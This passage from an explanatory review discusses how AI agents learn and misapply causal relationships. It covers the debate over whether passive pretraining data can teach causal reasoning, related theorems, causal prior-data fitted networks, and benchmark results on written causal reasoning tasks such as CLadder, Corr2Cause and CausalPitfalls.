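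Adding programming cues to the mathematics problems didn't teach the model to run Python on factual questions. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the model's competence. Its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% during training, while its accuracy on mathematics stayed flat, so it had no successful use of Python to associate with the cues. The meaning of the cues also mattered, since programming cues added to the factual questions raised needless searching by at most 3.5 points. A label that mentions the web was probably already associated with searching in the pretraining text, and the reward strengthened that association.

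For one cue, the researchers also varied the share of examples containing it that were factual questions. Needless searching rose by 8 to 12 points when that share was 80% or 90%, and hardly at all when it was 70% or below. A developer who knows which cue to look for might therefore easily fix the problem by adding the cue to some mathematics problems. The exact threshold is uncertain because the researchers trained each version once, for only 30 steps.

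The paper's remedy doesn't require knowing the cue. A second model, GPT-5 Nano, reads the question and each tool call, and judges whether a competent model could have answered without the tool. Each unnecessary call lowers the reward by 0.5, so a correct answer with two of them gets no reward. This brought needless searching close to zero without lowering accuracy on mathematics. The published results for the remedy cover only mathematics, where a model that had stopped searching altogether would score just as well, so they don't show whether the model still searches when a factual question requires it.

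### Missing ability and unused ability

We can tell whether an agent lacks an ability or fails to use it by removing the misleading material and asking again. Okumura's models were able to find the confounders, since one sentence was enough to make them do so. Yang's model rarely searched on the same mathematics problems without the cue, so it could already recognize that they didn't need a search. The model with planted notes was misled much less often when it had no memory, but removing the memory also lowered its accuracy on ordinary household tasks by 12 to 34 points.

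Xun's mixed model passes only in part, because it tends to predict a rise, and the version trained on both positive and negative effects shows no evidence of the ability. The portfolio agents are a different case, because they lacked information. However well an agent reasons, it can't tell from a single month's result how much was due to a lesson and how much to the market.

These faults also last for different lengths of time. A misleading table affects decisions made while it is in the context, and a misleading note can affect later decisions until someone deletes it. An association learned from rewards is in the weights, so it can affect every user whose prompt contains the cue. Yang's model could have answered without the search, but a user would have to know about the cue to remove it. A reminder to think about causes might be enough for the manager asking about meetings, but it would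 not help the portfolio agent, which has to draft the decision with and without its lesson to find out whether the lesson helps.

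## Whether training on passive data sets a limit

A developer can clean up a prompt, delete a misleading note or change a reward, but pretraining still uses passive data. In 2022, two machine learning researchers argued that this might keep models from becoming reliable agents, no matter how large they were or how much text they were trained on. Later experiments refuted part of this argument, and theorems gave the rest stronger support.

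### Shorts, sun and ice cream

The argument starts from the training objective, which rewards a model for learning any correlation that holds throughout its data, whether or not one thing causes the other.

Suppose a model sees what a man wears and buys, but not the weather. When he wears shorts, he buys ice cream on 90% of sunny days and 25% of other days. Those are the researchers' figures. To complete the example, assume that half of all days are sunny, that he wears shorts on 80% of sunny days and 20% of other days, and that shorts have no effect on his appetite for ice cream. Then:

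- P(ice cream | shorts) = 0.90 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.77
- P(ice cream | no shorts) = 0.90 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.38
- P(ice cream | do(shorts)) = 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.575

An agent that worked for an ice cream shop and relied on the first two numbers would get the man to wear shorts every day, expecting this to double his purchases on days when he would have worn trousers. But he would still buy ice cream on 57.5% of days.

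More data of the same kind doesn't help. Suppose people in a second town have the same habits, but only a fifth of days there are sunny. Shorts then go with ice cream 57.5% of the time, instead of 77%. A model trained on equal numbers of days from both towns, without knowing which is which, would predict 69% everywhere, which is too low for the first town and too high for the second. A million more days from each town would not change that prediction. Labelling each day with its town would correct the predictions but might not stop the agent from handing out shorts.

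The last step of the argument is that a predictor can do well as long as people choose their own clothes, but the correlation fails when the predictor's actions create situations that its data seldom contained. For example, a man might wear shorts on a cloudy day because somebody gave them to him. A comment on *Why I think scaling laws will continue to drive progress* later made the same point in Pearl's notation, saying that models learn P(X | Y) from static data but need P(X | do(A)) to act well.

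The two researchers thought it likely that training data contain spurious correlations, that models learn them during pretraining, and that deploying a model changes conditions too suddenly for continual retraining to keep up. But they did not claim to have proved that larger models would fail. They were much less sure whether a shorter stage of training after pretraining could fix the problem, which they considered the most important open question.

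### What the critics replied

One reply was that the training text explains causation, both through particular facts, such as that the moon causes tides, and through general lessons, such as that correlation is not causation. People also get most of their scientific knowledge from books rather than their own experiments. The researchers accepted that a model would learn to imitate such writing and that this takes some causal reasoning, but they doubted that its reasoning would be robust. Another participant objected that children learn about causes by dropping things and testing their parents' limits, which a model that only reads can't do. But dropping things teaches simple physics and does little to prepare anyone for statistical relationships among three or more variables, which people often get wrong until someone teaches them.

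Another reply was that large models must compress their data, and the true structure compresses best. For example, it is shorter to say that sun leads to shorts, ice cream and sunscreen than to describe a separate link between each pair. The researchers answered a similar suggestion by saying that a model can imagine a hidden variable, but can't learn from static data alone whether it has imagined the right one. The compression argument has some force when a hidden cause affects many things in the data, but little when the data contain only shorts and ice cream, because "shorts lead to ice cream" is then the shorter explanation.

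A model that learned the true causal structure would still predict ice cream at 77% when it saw shorts, because shorts are a sign of sun. It would also need the 57.5% figure for questions about acting, and would have to use the right figure for the task. A model can therefore predict very well and know the relevant causes, yet still choose badly because it treats a question about acting as a question about what usually follows.

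Critics also asked why a confused model wouldn't learn from its early failures and recover. The researchers answered that continued training with the same prediction objective might only teach it the new spurious correlations. They thought training the model on its own interactions would be better, but didn't know whether it would be enough. Their caution seems right for a model retrained on more records of other people's behaviour, but it is too pessimistic about records of the model's own choices. As Douglas and colleagues showed with their stock trader, those records work like a randomised trial if the choices don't depend on the hidden fact. For example, an agent that gave out shorts regardless of the weather would soon learn that shorts don't increase ice cream sales.

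### Learning to experiment by imitation

Passive data can include records of other people's experiments. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, tested whether an agent could learn from such records how to run its own experiments.

The simulator randomly generated a new causal graph over five variables, A to E, for every episode. Some variables were independent. Each of the others was a weighted sum of one or two earlier variables plus noise, and the simulator shrank negative values to a fifth of their size. At each step, the agent could set one variable to 4 or −4. It had five steps to explore, enough to set every variable once. It then received its goal, which was to make a particular variable as large as possible.

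The agent learned purely by behavioural cloning, from an expert who set each variable in turn, worked out the graph and then chose the best intervention. In the training data, D never influenced E, even indirectly, though a common cause could make them correlate. In the tests, D was the strongest influence on E. The network had separate inputs and actions for each variable, so nothing in its design made it apply what it had learned about A and B to D and E.

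The agent still earned close to the best possible reward. Lampinen and colleagues compared its choices with four simpler rules:

- Repeat the action that gave the goal variable its highest value.
- Pick the variable whose setting changed the goal most, and reverse the setting if the goal fell.
- Pick the variable with the steepest regression slope for the goal.
- Do the same after controlling for the other variables.

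The agent's choices matched the expert's significantly more often than they matched any of these rules. The first two rules can go wrong. Suppose E is 1.5 times D plus 0.5 times B, there is no noise, and the simulator shrinks negative totals to a fifth of their size. Setting D to −4 lowers E to −1.2, and setting B to 4 raises it to 2, so an agent following either rule would choose B. Setting D to 4, which is untested, would raise E to 6. When the researchers removed this shrinking, the simple rules came closer to the expert's choices, but the agent still matched them somewhat better.

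The agent needed to intervene to perform well. When Lampinen and colleagues replaced the exploration steps with passive observation, in both training and testing, performance was much worse, even on graphs of the kind used in training. The agent also did worse when the training data was less varied. The main experiment allowed 1,277 graph structures. With 428, the agent handled new links less well, and with 195 it did poorly and began to overfit. In a larger version with ten variables, a cue marked five as relevant. The agent learned to test each relevant variable once and leave the others alone, even for combinations it had never seen.

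This imitator avoided the problem with the prize and the frog because its expert had no hidden knowledge. Ortega and colleagues' expert already knew where the prize was, so the records never showed how to find out. Lampinen's expert began each episode knowing no more than the learner, and the records showed how it found everything out. Written records contain both kinds of expert. For example, a debugging log may include the failed attempts, like Lampinen's data, or only the final fix, like Ortega's.

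### Explanations that settle what the data leave open

Lampinen and colleagues also used a game with objects that differ in colour, shape and texture. In each episode, the agent earns a reward for picking the object that is unique in one of these properties, but it isn't told which property. It first gets three trials in which it can change an object's features and see whether picking the odd one out earns a reward. During training, the agent also had to predict sentences explaining the results, such as that the rewarded property was shape. Agents that did not have to predict these sentences learned the game much less well.

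In a harder version without experiments, the rewarded object was unique in colour, shape and texture at once. The three properties were perfectly confounded, so no number of examples could show which one mattered. The researchers trained agents to predict explanations that mentioned only one property, then gave them objects that were each unique in a different way. The agents picked the object that was unique in the property their explanations had mentioned, such as shape.

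So text can supply information missing from the observations, as the replies to the 2022 argument had suggested. But each of the three explanations fitted the data, and the agents followed whichever one they received, so they would presumably have followed a false one just as closely.

The last experiment used Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters that Google DeepMind had trained only to predict text. Its prompt contained four example games, in which the important property was always one of the same two. Chinchilla then played a game in which the third property was the important one. It chose well when the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning, but without them it did not generalise to the new property.

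The result showed that a language model could transfer an experimental strategy without training on its own actions. But Chinchilla had a lot of help. It chose from short lists of options, and the researchers selected the best of ten prompts for each condition. It also needed examples in which an expert tested colour, shape and texture every time, even after finding the answer. When the expert in the examples stopped after finding the answer, and texture was the new property, performance fell drastically, perhaps because the examples then never showed anyone testing texture. Chinchilla is now far behind current models, which can design and run much more complicated experiments.

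Lampinen and colleagues caution against overinterpreting their results. They expect agents with active training to develop more robust strategies, and their graphs were small and had no loops. They also don't deny that confounding is a problem, but their agents overcame it by experimenting or by receiving an explanation.

### What a robust agent must know

Another approach is to ask what any agent must have learned if it copes with change, however its developers trained it. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, consider an agent that makes a decision and receives a utility, a number that says how well things turned out. The agent's regret is the gap between the best achievable expected utility and its own:

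δ = E[U | best policy] − E[U | agent's policy]

A distribution shift here is an intervention on the environment, such as fixing a variable, adding a constant to it, or choosing at random among several such changes. By the theorem, if an agent's regret is zero under all such shifts, its choices determine the causal graph and the probabilities of everything that influences the utility. If the regret is small, the agent's choices determine an approximate model, which may lack some weak links and has errors that grow in proportion to δ. The theorem holds for all decision tasks that meet its assumptions, except a set of measure zero, as in the causal hierarchy theorem.

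*Summary of robust agents learn causal world model* gives the intuition that an agent can only keep utility high despite disturbances if it knows how the utility's causes work, and the causes of those causes, and so on. The proof makes this exact by finding the probability at which the agent's decision changes. For example, an agent bets each day on whether the man will buy ice cream. It is told that somebody will close the shop with probability p, and will otherwise make him wear shorts. The true chance of a purchase is (1 − p) × 0.575, so the best agent bets on a purchase until p reaches 13%, and against one after that. An agent that relied on the correlation would use 0.77 instead of 0.575 and switch at 35%. Anyone who sees an optimal agent switch at 13% can calculate the 0.575. If it also switches at 13% when somebody makes the man wear trousers, then wearing shorts has no effect on whether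 he buys ice cream.

The theorem makes several assumptions:

- The agent must do well under shifts in every variable of the environment, including variables it can't see, such as the sun.
- It knows which shift has occurred. This makes its task easier, so an agent that copes without being told must know at least as much.
- The best decision depends on the state of the environment. Otherwise an agent could always do the same thing and need no knowledge.
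- The decision affects the utility without changing the environment, as a bet on ice cream does and a gift of shorts does not.

The last assumption excludes most of what language model agents do, because their actions usually change their surroundings. In *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) proved a version of the result without this assumption.

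The theorem only describes agents that are robust to an enormous range of shifts, though people sometimes take it as evidence that capable models in general understand causes. No benchmark contains more than a few of these shifts. An agent that handles only those few may have learned part of the causal model, or may have found a shortcut that works in just those cases. "Learned" here means only that an outsider could reconstruct the model from the agent's choices, which doesn't show that the agent uses anything like that model to make them.

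The theorem also doesn't establish whether training can produce such an agent. It supports the 2022 argument on this point because, as Richens and Everitt point out, an agent can't learn the causal model if the training data don't identify it, and so can't be robust. For example, a model that sees only the joint frequencies of X and Y generally can't tell whether X causes Y or Y causes X, which it would need to know to keep predicting Y after somebody intervenes on X.

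### Agents that can reach many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related result for agents that pursue new goals in a familiar environment. A goal here can consist of up to n steps to achieve in order. The agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Its choices then determine the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

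√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 1/2 and the agent is always within 10% of the best possible success rate, the error is at most 0.24 for goals of 11 steps and 0.07 for goals of 101 steps. In the proof, the agent repeatedly chooses between two incompatible goals. Each choice shows which goal is more likely to succeed, and enough choices narrow down the probability. An agent that can achieve long chains of goals must therefore predict the results of its own actions accurately. This doesn't hold for an agent that cares only about the immediate result, because the probabilities can't be inferred even from perfect choices of that kind.

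The researchers tried this in a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agent failed completely at some goals, but they still recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agent mastered longer goals. The agent had learned from recorded sequences of actions. These data were passive but not observational, because the actions had been chosen at random.

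The theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole state of the environment, so there can be no hidden confounder like the sun. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the state. Even with full observation, an agent needs less causal knowledge for new goals than for new environments. For new goals, it must know the effects of its actions, but not whether X causes Y or Y causes X when the two change together. An agent may therefore carry out many different jobs on one company's servers and still fail after somebody changes how the servers depend on each other.

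### Training on rules and on simulated experiments

If ordinary text teaches causal reasoning unreliably, developers can write better training data. In *Teaching Transformers Causal Reasoning through Axiomatic Training* (2024), researchers trained transformers on demonstrations of two rules. The first, transitivity, is that if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. The second, d-separation, is a way to tell from a causal graph which variables become independent once others are known. In the chain A → B → C, for instance, someone who knows B learns nothing more about C by also learning A. When the training examples were varied enough, the models learned to apply the rules repeatedly, which let them answer questions about more complex graphs than those they were trained on.

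This is good evidence that passive training can teach a rule and not just its instances. But the rules apply to a graph someone has already supplied. Transitivity also assumes that effects don't cancel out. For example, cold weather makes a good thermostat run the furnace harder, and the furnace warms the house, but the cold doesn't change the indoor temperature.

Prior-data fitted networks go further and learn to estimate effects from data. *Causal Foundation Models* (2026) describes how they work. A program draws artificial data sets from a prior, which is a distribution over the processes that might produce real data. A transformer receives one data set as context, together with a new case x, and training lowers −log q(y | x, data), where q is the transformer's predicted probability of the correct answer y. After training on many data sets, the network takes a real one as context and immediately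 predicts the answer for a new case, without changing its weights. Xun's small models learned in much the same way.

For causal questions, the program draws structural causal models, so it can also calculate what an intervention would do. *Do-PFN* (2025) trains a network to predict the distribution of outcomes after an intervention. Another network, CausalPFN, estimates the average effect of a treatment on people with characteristics x, as *Temporal Causal Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Panel Data with Learned Reliability Signals* (2026) explains:

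τ(x) = E[ Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x ]

Y(1) is a person's outcome with the treatment and Y(0) is the same person's outcome without it. Real records never contain both, but a simulator can produce both.

These networks never act, but they can answer questions about interventions from observational data because the prior contains the assumptions that the data lack. *Joint Learning of Factual and Counterfactual Worlds for Causal Prior-data Fitted Networks* (2026) notes that such networks differ mainly in which causal structures their priors allow, and that an estimate is valid only if the real data fit the prior. *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (2026) tested this in different settings. In the back-door setting, the data include the variables the network needs to adjust for. In the front-door setting, a confounder is hidden, but the treatment works entirely through a recorded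 intermediate step, so the effect can be calculated with a different formula.

| Error in the default condition | Back-door | Front-door |
|---|---|---|
| CausalPFN | 0.208 ± 0.062 | 0.485 ± 0.117 |
| Do-PFN | 0.360 ± 0.071 | 0.368 ± 0.074 |
| A method built for that setting | 0.143 ± 0.054 | 0.227 ± 0.031 |

CausalPFN's error more than doubled when the setting changed. Do-PFN's error was high in both settings and hardly changed. The lowest error in each setting came from a method for which someone had chosen the right formula in advance. *Foundation Models for Causal Inference via Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) recommends that a person who knows the subject decide whether the data can answer the question, and that the network do only the statistics.

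A wrong prior can also distort the answer when the data fit the general setting. *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (2026) calls this "prior-induced confounding bias". For example, if the simulated data sets usually had weak confounding, the network may correct too little when the real confounding is strong.

The networks also don't reliably warn their users. *Temporal Causal Prior-Data Fitted Networks* argues that existing networks can't tell a real effect from a confounded association, or flag an effect that the data don't determine. That is slightly overstated for networks such as Do-PFN, which predict a whole distribution and could show uncertainty by making it wide. But if a network assumes there are no hidden confounders, its distribution won't reflect the possibility of one. Given the kidney-stone records without the column for stone size,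 such a network would probably rate the keyhole operation as better.

### Which claims survive

Passive training does not always limit a system to learning associations. Lampinen and colleagues trained an agent only to predict recorded actions, and it then discovered and used a causal link that its training data had excluded. They quote Pearl, who made the broadest claim about a limit. He argued that a system that optimises some property of observed data, without reference to the world outside the data, stays at the level of association whatever its objective. The agent's behaviour shows that this is wrong as a claim about all passive training. Pearl's claim holds if "observed data" means data without interventions, explanations or causal assumptions, but pretraining text contains all of these.

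If the records of a particular system leave out something that influences both an action and its outcome, they generally don't determine the action's effect, however large the model is. To learn the effect, an agent needs an experiment, a reliable statement from someone who knows, or an assumption that happens to be true. A human analyst with the same records would need the same things, so the limit comes from the missing information, not from neural networks.

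The most important claim for current agents is that, in practice, they will act on correlations even when they have the knowledge to do better. None of the theorems settles this. Yue and colleagues' gameplay study found that larger models relied less on copying earlier actions, but not that they had found the true causes. Later training on real results can correct a spurious association, but only if the association fails in some of the training tasks. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, reliance on a misleading cue persisted through training with rewards because the cue almost always appeared with questions that needed a search.

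How much the narrower limit matters depends on which experiments the agent can do. An agent that runs an ice cream shop can give out shorts on randomly chosen days and compare sales with other days. An agent that advises on a single operation can't observe the same patient both with and without it, so it has to rely on what other people have tested and written down.

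## Written tests of causal reasoning

An agent that can't run an experiment has to work out the effect of an action from what it reads. Researchers mostly test this skill with written questions, because a program can generate thousands of them and calculate the right answers. The model takes no action in these tests, and nearly all the questions are explicitly about causes.

### A causal graph stated in words

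CLadder, which Jin and colleagues released in 2023, covers all three of Pearl's levels. Each question describes a small causal graph in words, gives some probabilities and asks for a yes or a no. Here is an invented question at the level of intervention:

> Rain affects whether Ann takes the bus, and both rain and the bus affect whether she is late. On dry days she is late 20% of the time when she walks and 10% when she takes the bus. On rainy days she is late 60% of the time when she walks and 50% when she takes the bus. It rains on half of all days. She takes the bus on 90% of rainy days and 10% of dry days. If someone made her take the bus every day, would she be late more often than if she always walked?

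The adjustment formula gives 30% for the bus (halfway between 10% and 50%) and 40% for walking, so the answer is no. From Ann's records alone, the answer would seem to be yes, because she is late on 46% of her bus days and only 24% of her walking days. This difference arises because she mostly takes the bus in the rain. A question at the level of association could ask about this difference. A counterfactual question could ask whether she would have been late today if she had taken the bus.

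The models of 2023 scored only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing, and Jin and colleagues concluded that language models "may still be far from reasoning reliably about causality". In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) used CLadder's program to generate 9,866 questions and tested a series of OpenAI models on them. GPT-3.5 got 55.5% right and GPT-4 got 71.0%. GPT-5.5 got 81.4% when it answered immediately and 94.7% when it could reason first. Earlier reasoning models had come close to this on a sample of 100 CLadder questions, for which *CRAwDAD* (2025) reports 92.0% for DeepSeek-R1 and 89.0% for OpenAI's o1.

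Clarke and colleagues doubt that these scores measure causal reasoning. In many CLadder questions about the effect of an action, comparing the first two probabilities is enough. In Ann's case 10% is less than 20%, so a solver that ignored the rain, the graph and all the other numbers would also answer no. To find out how far such patterns go, they trained a random forest, a simple classifier that combines many decision trees. Its inputs were features such as the length of the question and whether the first probability was larger than the second. It got 86.8% right:

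| | Random forest | GPT-5.5 with reasoning | GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect of an action | 96.8% | 99.6% | 99.1% |
| Collider bias | 100.0% | 94.5% | 69.7% |
| Whether to compare overall or case by case | 62.2% | 92.4% | 92.4% |
| Counterfactuals with fixed rules | 48.6% | 94.0% | 93.4% |
| All ten types of question | 86.8% | 94.7% | 93.5% |

Clarke and colleagues think the language models most likely learned patterns like these from copies of CLadder in their training data. Exposure is plausible because more than 20 other studies have used the data and many public copies exist. The patterns are also easy to learn. Four open models that had probably never seen CLadder scored 52% to 64% at first, and all of them scored above 80% after training on 2,000 examples.

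However, the table fits this explanation poorly. Collider questions have a fixed answer, "no" if the question asks whether one thing affects another and "yes" if it asks whether it doesn't. A model that had absorbed the program's patterns should do best on these questions, but GPT-5.6 Sol did worst on them. On counterfactuals with fixed rules, where the random forest did no better than chance, both language models got more than 93% right. GPT-5.5 also scored 94.1% on a version with nonsense words for variables and 95.2% on one whose stories contradict common sense, so it can't have relied on remembered facts.

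Clarke and colleagues also removed parts of the questions. Deleting the graph and the background lowered the scores of five leading models by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. This is weaker evidence against the models than it seems, because the graph can be partly inferred from the numbers. For example, a reader can guess that rain matters if a question lists Ann's lateness separately for wet and dry days. When the researchers deleted probabilities that the calculation needs, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above 50%. The researchers treat any score above 50% as a sign of shortcuts, but sensible guessing can also produce one. Someone who knew only that Ann is late 10% of the time by bus would bet that she is late more often when she walks. If the missing number were equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, such bets would win three times in four on average. This explanation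 doesn't work when all the numbers are deleted, although the plot of a realistic story may still reveal the answer.

GPT-5.2 always answered one question correctly, but almost always got it wrong when "hard-working" was changed to "working". On CounterBench, a separate set of counterfactual questions, every OpenAI model tested scored between 48.6% and 52.2%. Clarke and colleagues interpret these scores as a failure to generalise. But GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol differ greatly in ability, so the fact that both scored near chance might also point to a fault in the prompts or the answer key.

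Reasoning models can probably do the calculation when the question includes the causal graph and the numbers, but an agent at work seldom receives either stated explicitly.

### Causes from a list of correlations

Corr2Cause, which Jin and other colleagues published in 2024, withholds the graph. It contains over 200,000 examples, each with a list of correlations among variables named by letters and a causal claim to judge. An invented example:

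> A correlates with C, and B correlates with C. A is independent of B. There are no other variables. Does A directly cause C?

Corr2Cause accepts a causal claim only if it holds in every graph that fits the stated correlations. If A and B each correlate with C but not with each other, the claim that A causes C is correct. Both arrows must point into C, because if C caused A or B, then A and B would correlate through C. If A and B do correlate, but become independent once C is known, three graphs fit: A → C → B, B → C → A, and one in which C causes both. The same claim is then rejected, because A causes C in only the first graph. The test assumes that independencies come from the graph, not from effects that happen to cancel out.

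About 85% of the answers are no, so a model can score 85% by rejecting everything. According to *Structured Thinking Matters* (2025), some older models did nearly that. Researchers therefore report F1, which combines precision (how many of the model's yes answers are right) with recall (how many of the true claims it accepts):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A model that always says no has an F1 of zero. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025), in *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, compared the original results with those of two reasoning models:

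| | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 20.4 | 62.8% |
| GPT-4, original test | 29.1 | 64.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1, one prompt | 64.6 | 86.0% |
| o3-mini, one prompt | 66.3 | 90.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, four prompts | 79.8 | 93.3% |
| o3-mini, four prompts | 83.8 | 95.3% |

The four prompts follow the PC algorithm, a standard method for recovering causal graphs from independencies. The model first finds which variables are directly linked, then which links meet in a collider, then which other arrows follow, and finally whether the claim holds. On the first two steps, o3-mini had F1 scores of 1.00 and 0.99. It couldn't have produced these intermediate results from memorised yes-or-no answers.

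Even the single prompt named the algorithm and listed its steps, so the instructions may account for part of the improvement over GPT-4. The scores show that these models can follow a method for causal discovery, but give little evidence of whether they would use one without being told to.

Models trained on the test's own examples reason much less reliably. In the original study, RoBERTa, a small model, reached an F1 of 94.7 after this training, but only 55.5 when the researchers paraphrased the questions. Renaming the variables cut a trained GPT-3's F1 from 85.5 to 47.0. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar left testing the robustness of the newer models to later work.

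### Interventions and familiar names

A wrong answer to a CLadder question could come from bad arithmetic. Kasetty, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Interventional Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, took out the numbers and asked only how an intervention changes a graph:

> A causes B, and B causes C. Someone sets B from outside. Does A still cause a change in C?

Once someone sets B, A no longer influences C, because A influenced C only through B, and B no longer responds to A. The correct answer for variables u and v is C_uv(G) − C_uv(G′), where G is the original graph, G′ is the graph without the arrows into the variable that someone set, and C_uv is 1 if u influences v and 0 if not. The result is 1 if the intervention breaks the influence and 0 if it changes nothing. A model that believed A never influenced C could get some of these questions right by accident,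 so Kasetty and colleagues gave credit only if it also answered correctly about the original graph.

They used graphs of two or three variables. With random letters as names, GPT-4-turbo scored between 93% and 100% on every combination of graph and intervention, while Meta's LLaMA-2 scored between 16% and 69%. The researchers then took names from the Tübingen pairs, whose causal directions models can often recall. They expected a remembered fact to get in the way when an intervention broke exactly that link. These are the scores for the two-variable graph, with 15 sets of names for each cell:

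| | Random letters | Familiar names, true cause | Familiar names, no known link |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 80% | 80% | 53% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 93% | 80% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 93% | 73% |

Remembered facts did little to lower the models' scores. Three of the models did worst when the prompt claimed a causal link between familiar things that have none. Models also had to accept the stated causal graph to get credit, so some of these errors may be refusals to accept an absurd premise. With 15 cases per cell, the smaller differences could be due to chance.

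Names and wording mattered more in stories. Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Struggle to Balance Reasoning and World Knowledge in Causal Narrative Understanding*, asked GPT-4o about stories describing chains of events, including one in which a stressful job causes lost sleep, which causes happiness. When a story contradicted common knowledge, the model often answered from common knowledge. It also tended to treat the event mentioned first as the cause, so it did much worse on stories told in reverse order. People given a sample of the stories identified the causal order more than 98% of the time.

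Accuracy on the backwards stories rose by about 50% when GPT-4o wrote down the whole causal graph and a simple program read the answer off it. The gain disappeared when the model was given the story again along with its own graph. In Xun's experiments, too, a model did better once the misleading material was out of its context.

In *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that language models can judge a product by its name instead of the data. They gave three models records in which a drink either improved or harmed health, and named the drink either HealthPlus or UltraSugar. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash called HealthPlus beneficial and UltraSugar harmful regardless of the data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet called the drink beneficial in all four combinations of name and data.

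### Data sets with statistical traps

The brand names were a side experiment. Du and colleagues' main contribution is CausalPitfalls, a benchmark that gives a model raw data in which an obvious analysis goes wrong. An invented question of this type:

> Here are 500 patient records with columns for age group, drug and recovery. Evaluate whether the drug causally affects recovery.

The data contain a Simpson's paradox, in which the drug looks helpful overall but harms both age groups. A model that only compares the overall rates gets no credit.

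The benchmark has 15 challenges in six categories: confounding, experiments, counterfactuals, mediation (effects that pass through an intermediate variable), discovery of the causal graph, and whether a result carries over to another population or time. Each challenge has five data sets and five versions of its question, for a total of 75 data sets and 75 question versions. Ten models answered both directly and with the help of code. For direct answers, they read the raw data and could not use code. For code-assisted answers, they saw the column names and ten rows, wrote a Python program, and interpreted its output. GPT-4o graded the answers against detailed rubrics. Its scores differed from those of three statistics students by an average of 11% of the available points.

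| Score out of 100 | Direct | With code | With code and one repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 13.7 | 13.2 | 15.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 14.4 | 7.7 | 17.6 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 17.0 | 20.6 | 20.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.9 | 12.9 | 19.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 19.8 | 19.9 | 20.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.4 | 31.8 | 33.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 25.2 | 37.3 | 38.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26.2 | 29.4 | 30.2 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 32.4 | 36.1 | 36.7 |
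| o4-mini | 40.7 | 43.0 | 45.2 |

The ten models' average score rose from 23.2 to 25.2 when they wrote code. When models could see the error message from a crashed program and try once more, the average reached 27.7, and every model scored higher than it had without code. The weaker models had lost points mainly because their programs didn't run.

Using code had mixed effects in Du and colleagues' results, although they describe the gains as substantial across every task. On Simpson's paradox, code raised o4-mini's score from 46.9 to 76.0 and GPT-4.1's from 25.7 to 62.3. But o4-mini's score fell in three of the six categories, including causal graph discovery, where it dropped from 37.0 to 26.7. This pattern makes sense because a program can calculate recovery rates by age group exactly, which is hard to do by reading 500 rows, but someone still has to decide to split by age.

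Some rubrics gave points for confidence intervals, diagnostic checks and a discussion of limitations, and no answer could exceed 1,000 tokens, so the low scores don't mean that most conclusions were wrong. The models also found traps where there were none. Given real figures on research grants in the Netherlands, they blamed gender bias or Simpson's paradox for differences that a careful analysis attributes to chance.

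All ten models are now old, and current agents can write, run and correct many programs. Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026), in *CausalDS*, tested twelve such agents on invented stories with data files. Some of their questions can't be answered from the story and the data, and the agent then has to decline. An invented example:

> A free bus pass makes people more likely to use the gym. General health, which nobody recorded, affects both gym use and sick days. How much does gym use change the average number of sick days? Write "null" if the available information is not enough to answer.

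The right answer is "null". The bus pass is an instrument, a variable that influences the action and is connected to the outcome only through that action. Economists often use instruments to estimate effects, but to get the average effect on everyone they need a further assumption, such as that the gym helps everybody equally, and the story doesn't include one.

Every agent recovered the causal graphs from the stories almost perfectly, and code or tool failures were the rarest type of failure. The most common reasoning error was claiming that an effect could be calculated when the graph did not allow it, usually because of an instrumental variable. Some agents answered nearly every answerable question correctly but declined only about half of the unanswerable ones. GPT-6 Astra did best. On a set of tasks modelled on real data sets, it passed 96.1% of those with a single right answer, including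 those it should decline, and on a harder set it passed 90.4%.

The 95% intervals for the agents' numerical estimates missed the true effect more than 5% of the time. In three quarters of the misses, the interval was in the right place but too narrow. Leban and colleagues did not run the agents without tools, so their results don't show how much code helped. Together with CausalPitfalls, the results suggest that code removes calculation errors but doesn't stop an agent that relies on correlations from choosing the wrong thing to calculate.

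### Noticing without being asked

When an agent that manages an advertising budget is asked to improve sales, the request doesn't mention confounders. CausalPitfalls gives some idea of how models perform as such hints are removed, because it presents each question in five versions with progressively fewer hints. For Simpson's paradox, the easiest version names the confounder and asks the model to adjust for it, while the hardest asks only whether the treatment causally affects the outcome.

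From the easiest versions to the hardest, o4-mini's score fell from 60.7 to 17.8 when it answered directly and from 56.7 to 32.8 when it used code, so code helped most when there were no hints. GPT-4.1 with code fell from 57.8 to 19.7. The grading accounts for part of these drops. The easy versions include a request for confidence intervals, and a model is less likely to earn the points for an interval without that request. But even the hardest version contains the word "causally", so the drops don't include any effect of removing that word.

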